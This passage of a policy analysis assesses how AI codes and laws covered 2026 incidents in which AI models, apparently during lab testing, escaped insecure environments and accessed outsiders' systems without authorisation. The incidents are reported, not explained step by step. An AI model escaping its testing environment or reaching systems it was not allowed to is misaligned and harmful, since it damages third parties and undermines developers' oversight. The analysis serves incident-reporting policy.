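Two of the Hiroshima code's actions clearly applied. Under Action 1, developers should test their models in secure environments, and these environments were not secure. Under Action 4, they should share information about security risks and incidents with other developers, governments and the public. Action 2, on monitoring, is less relevant because it mainly concerns systems already in use.

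The code provides little basis for judging what the companies did next. Anthropic published its findings within about a week of discovering the first three incidents, while Google waited until a newspaper had the story. Both could argue that they had shared information responsibly, because the G7 set no deadline and did not say which incidents the public should hear about.

The Bletchley Declaration's warning about unintended problems of control described the danger quite well. But the signatory governments asked companies to be open only about their plans, not about incidents, so a company could have stayed silent about an incident without violating the declaration.

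Anthropic's July report gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for the company's review and does not mention the Hiroshima code, the Bletchley Declaration or any legal duty. Google's incidents became public because of journalists. A competitor's example and pressure from the press therefore explain these disclosures better than either declaration does.

Years of summits and codes may have created an expectation of openness that influenced OpenAI and Anthropic, even though they did not cite it. But Google faced the same expectation and had twice reported on how it follows the Hiroshima code. Bletchley's clearest contribution was indirect. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government launched at the summit, reported a separate incident from its own tests of an Anthropic model.

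### What the law could add

American law did not fill the gap. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter that asked Meta whether it had notified any federal agency and called for disclosure obligations. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided even the OpenAI case fell below the reporting threshold in its law, SB 53. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered the case.

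OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This suggests that an embarrassing incident can do more than a declaration to make a company accept regulation.

The European Union had stronger powers, including the power to demand information from developers, which nobody has under the Hiroshima code. Under the AI Act, developers must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident has to be to qualify. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

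The reach of those powers is uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that developers had to report the OpenAI incident, but that the duty may not cover future ones. Legislators could remove much of the doubt by stating that the duty applies to tests before release and to any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems, even if the model stops before causing damage.
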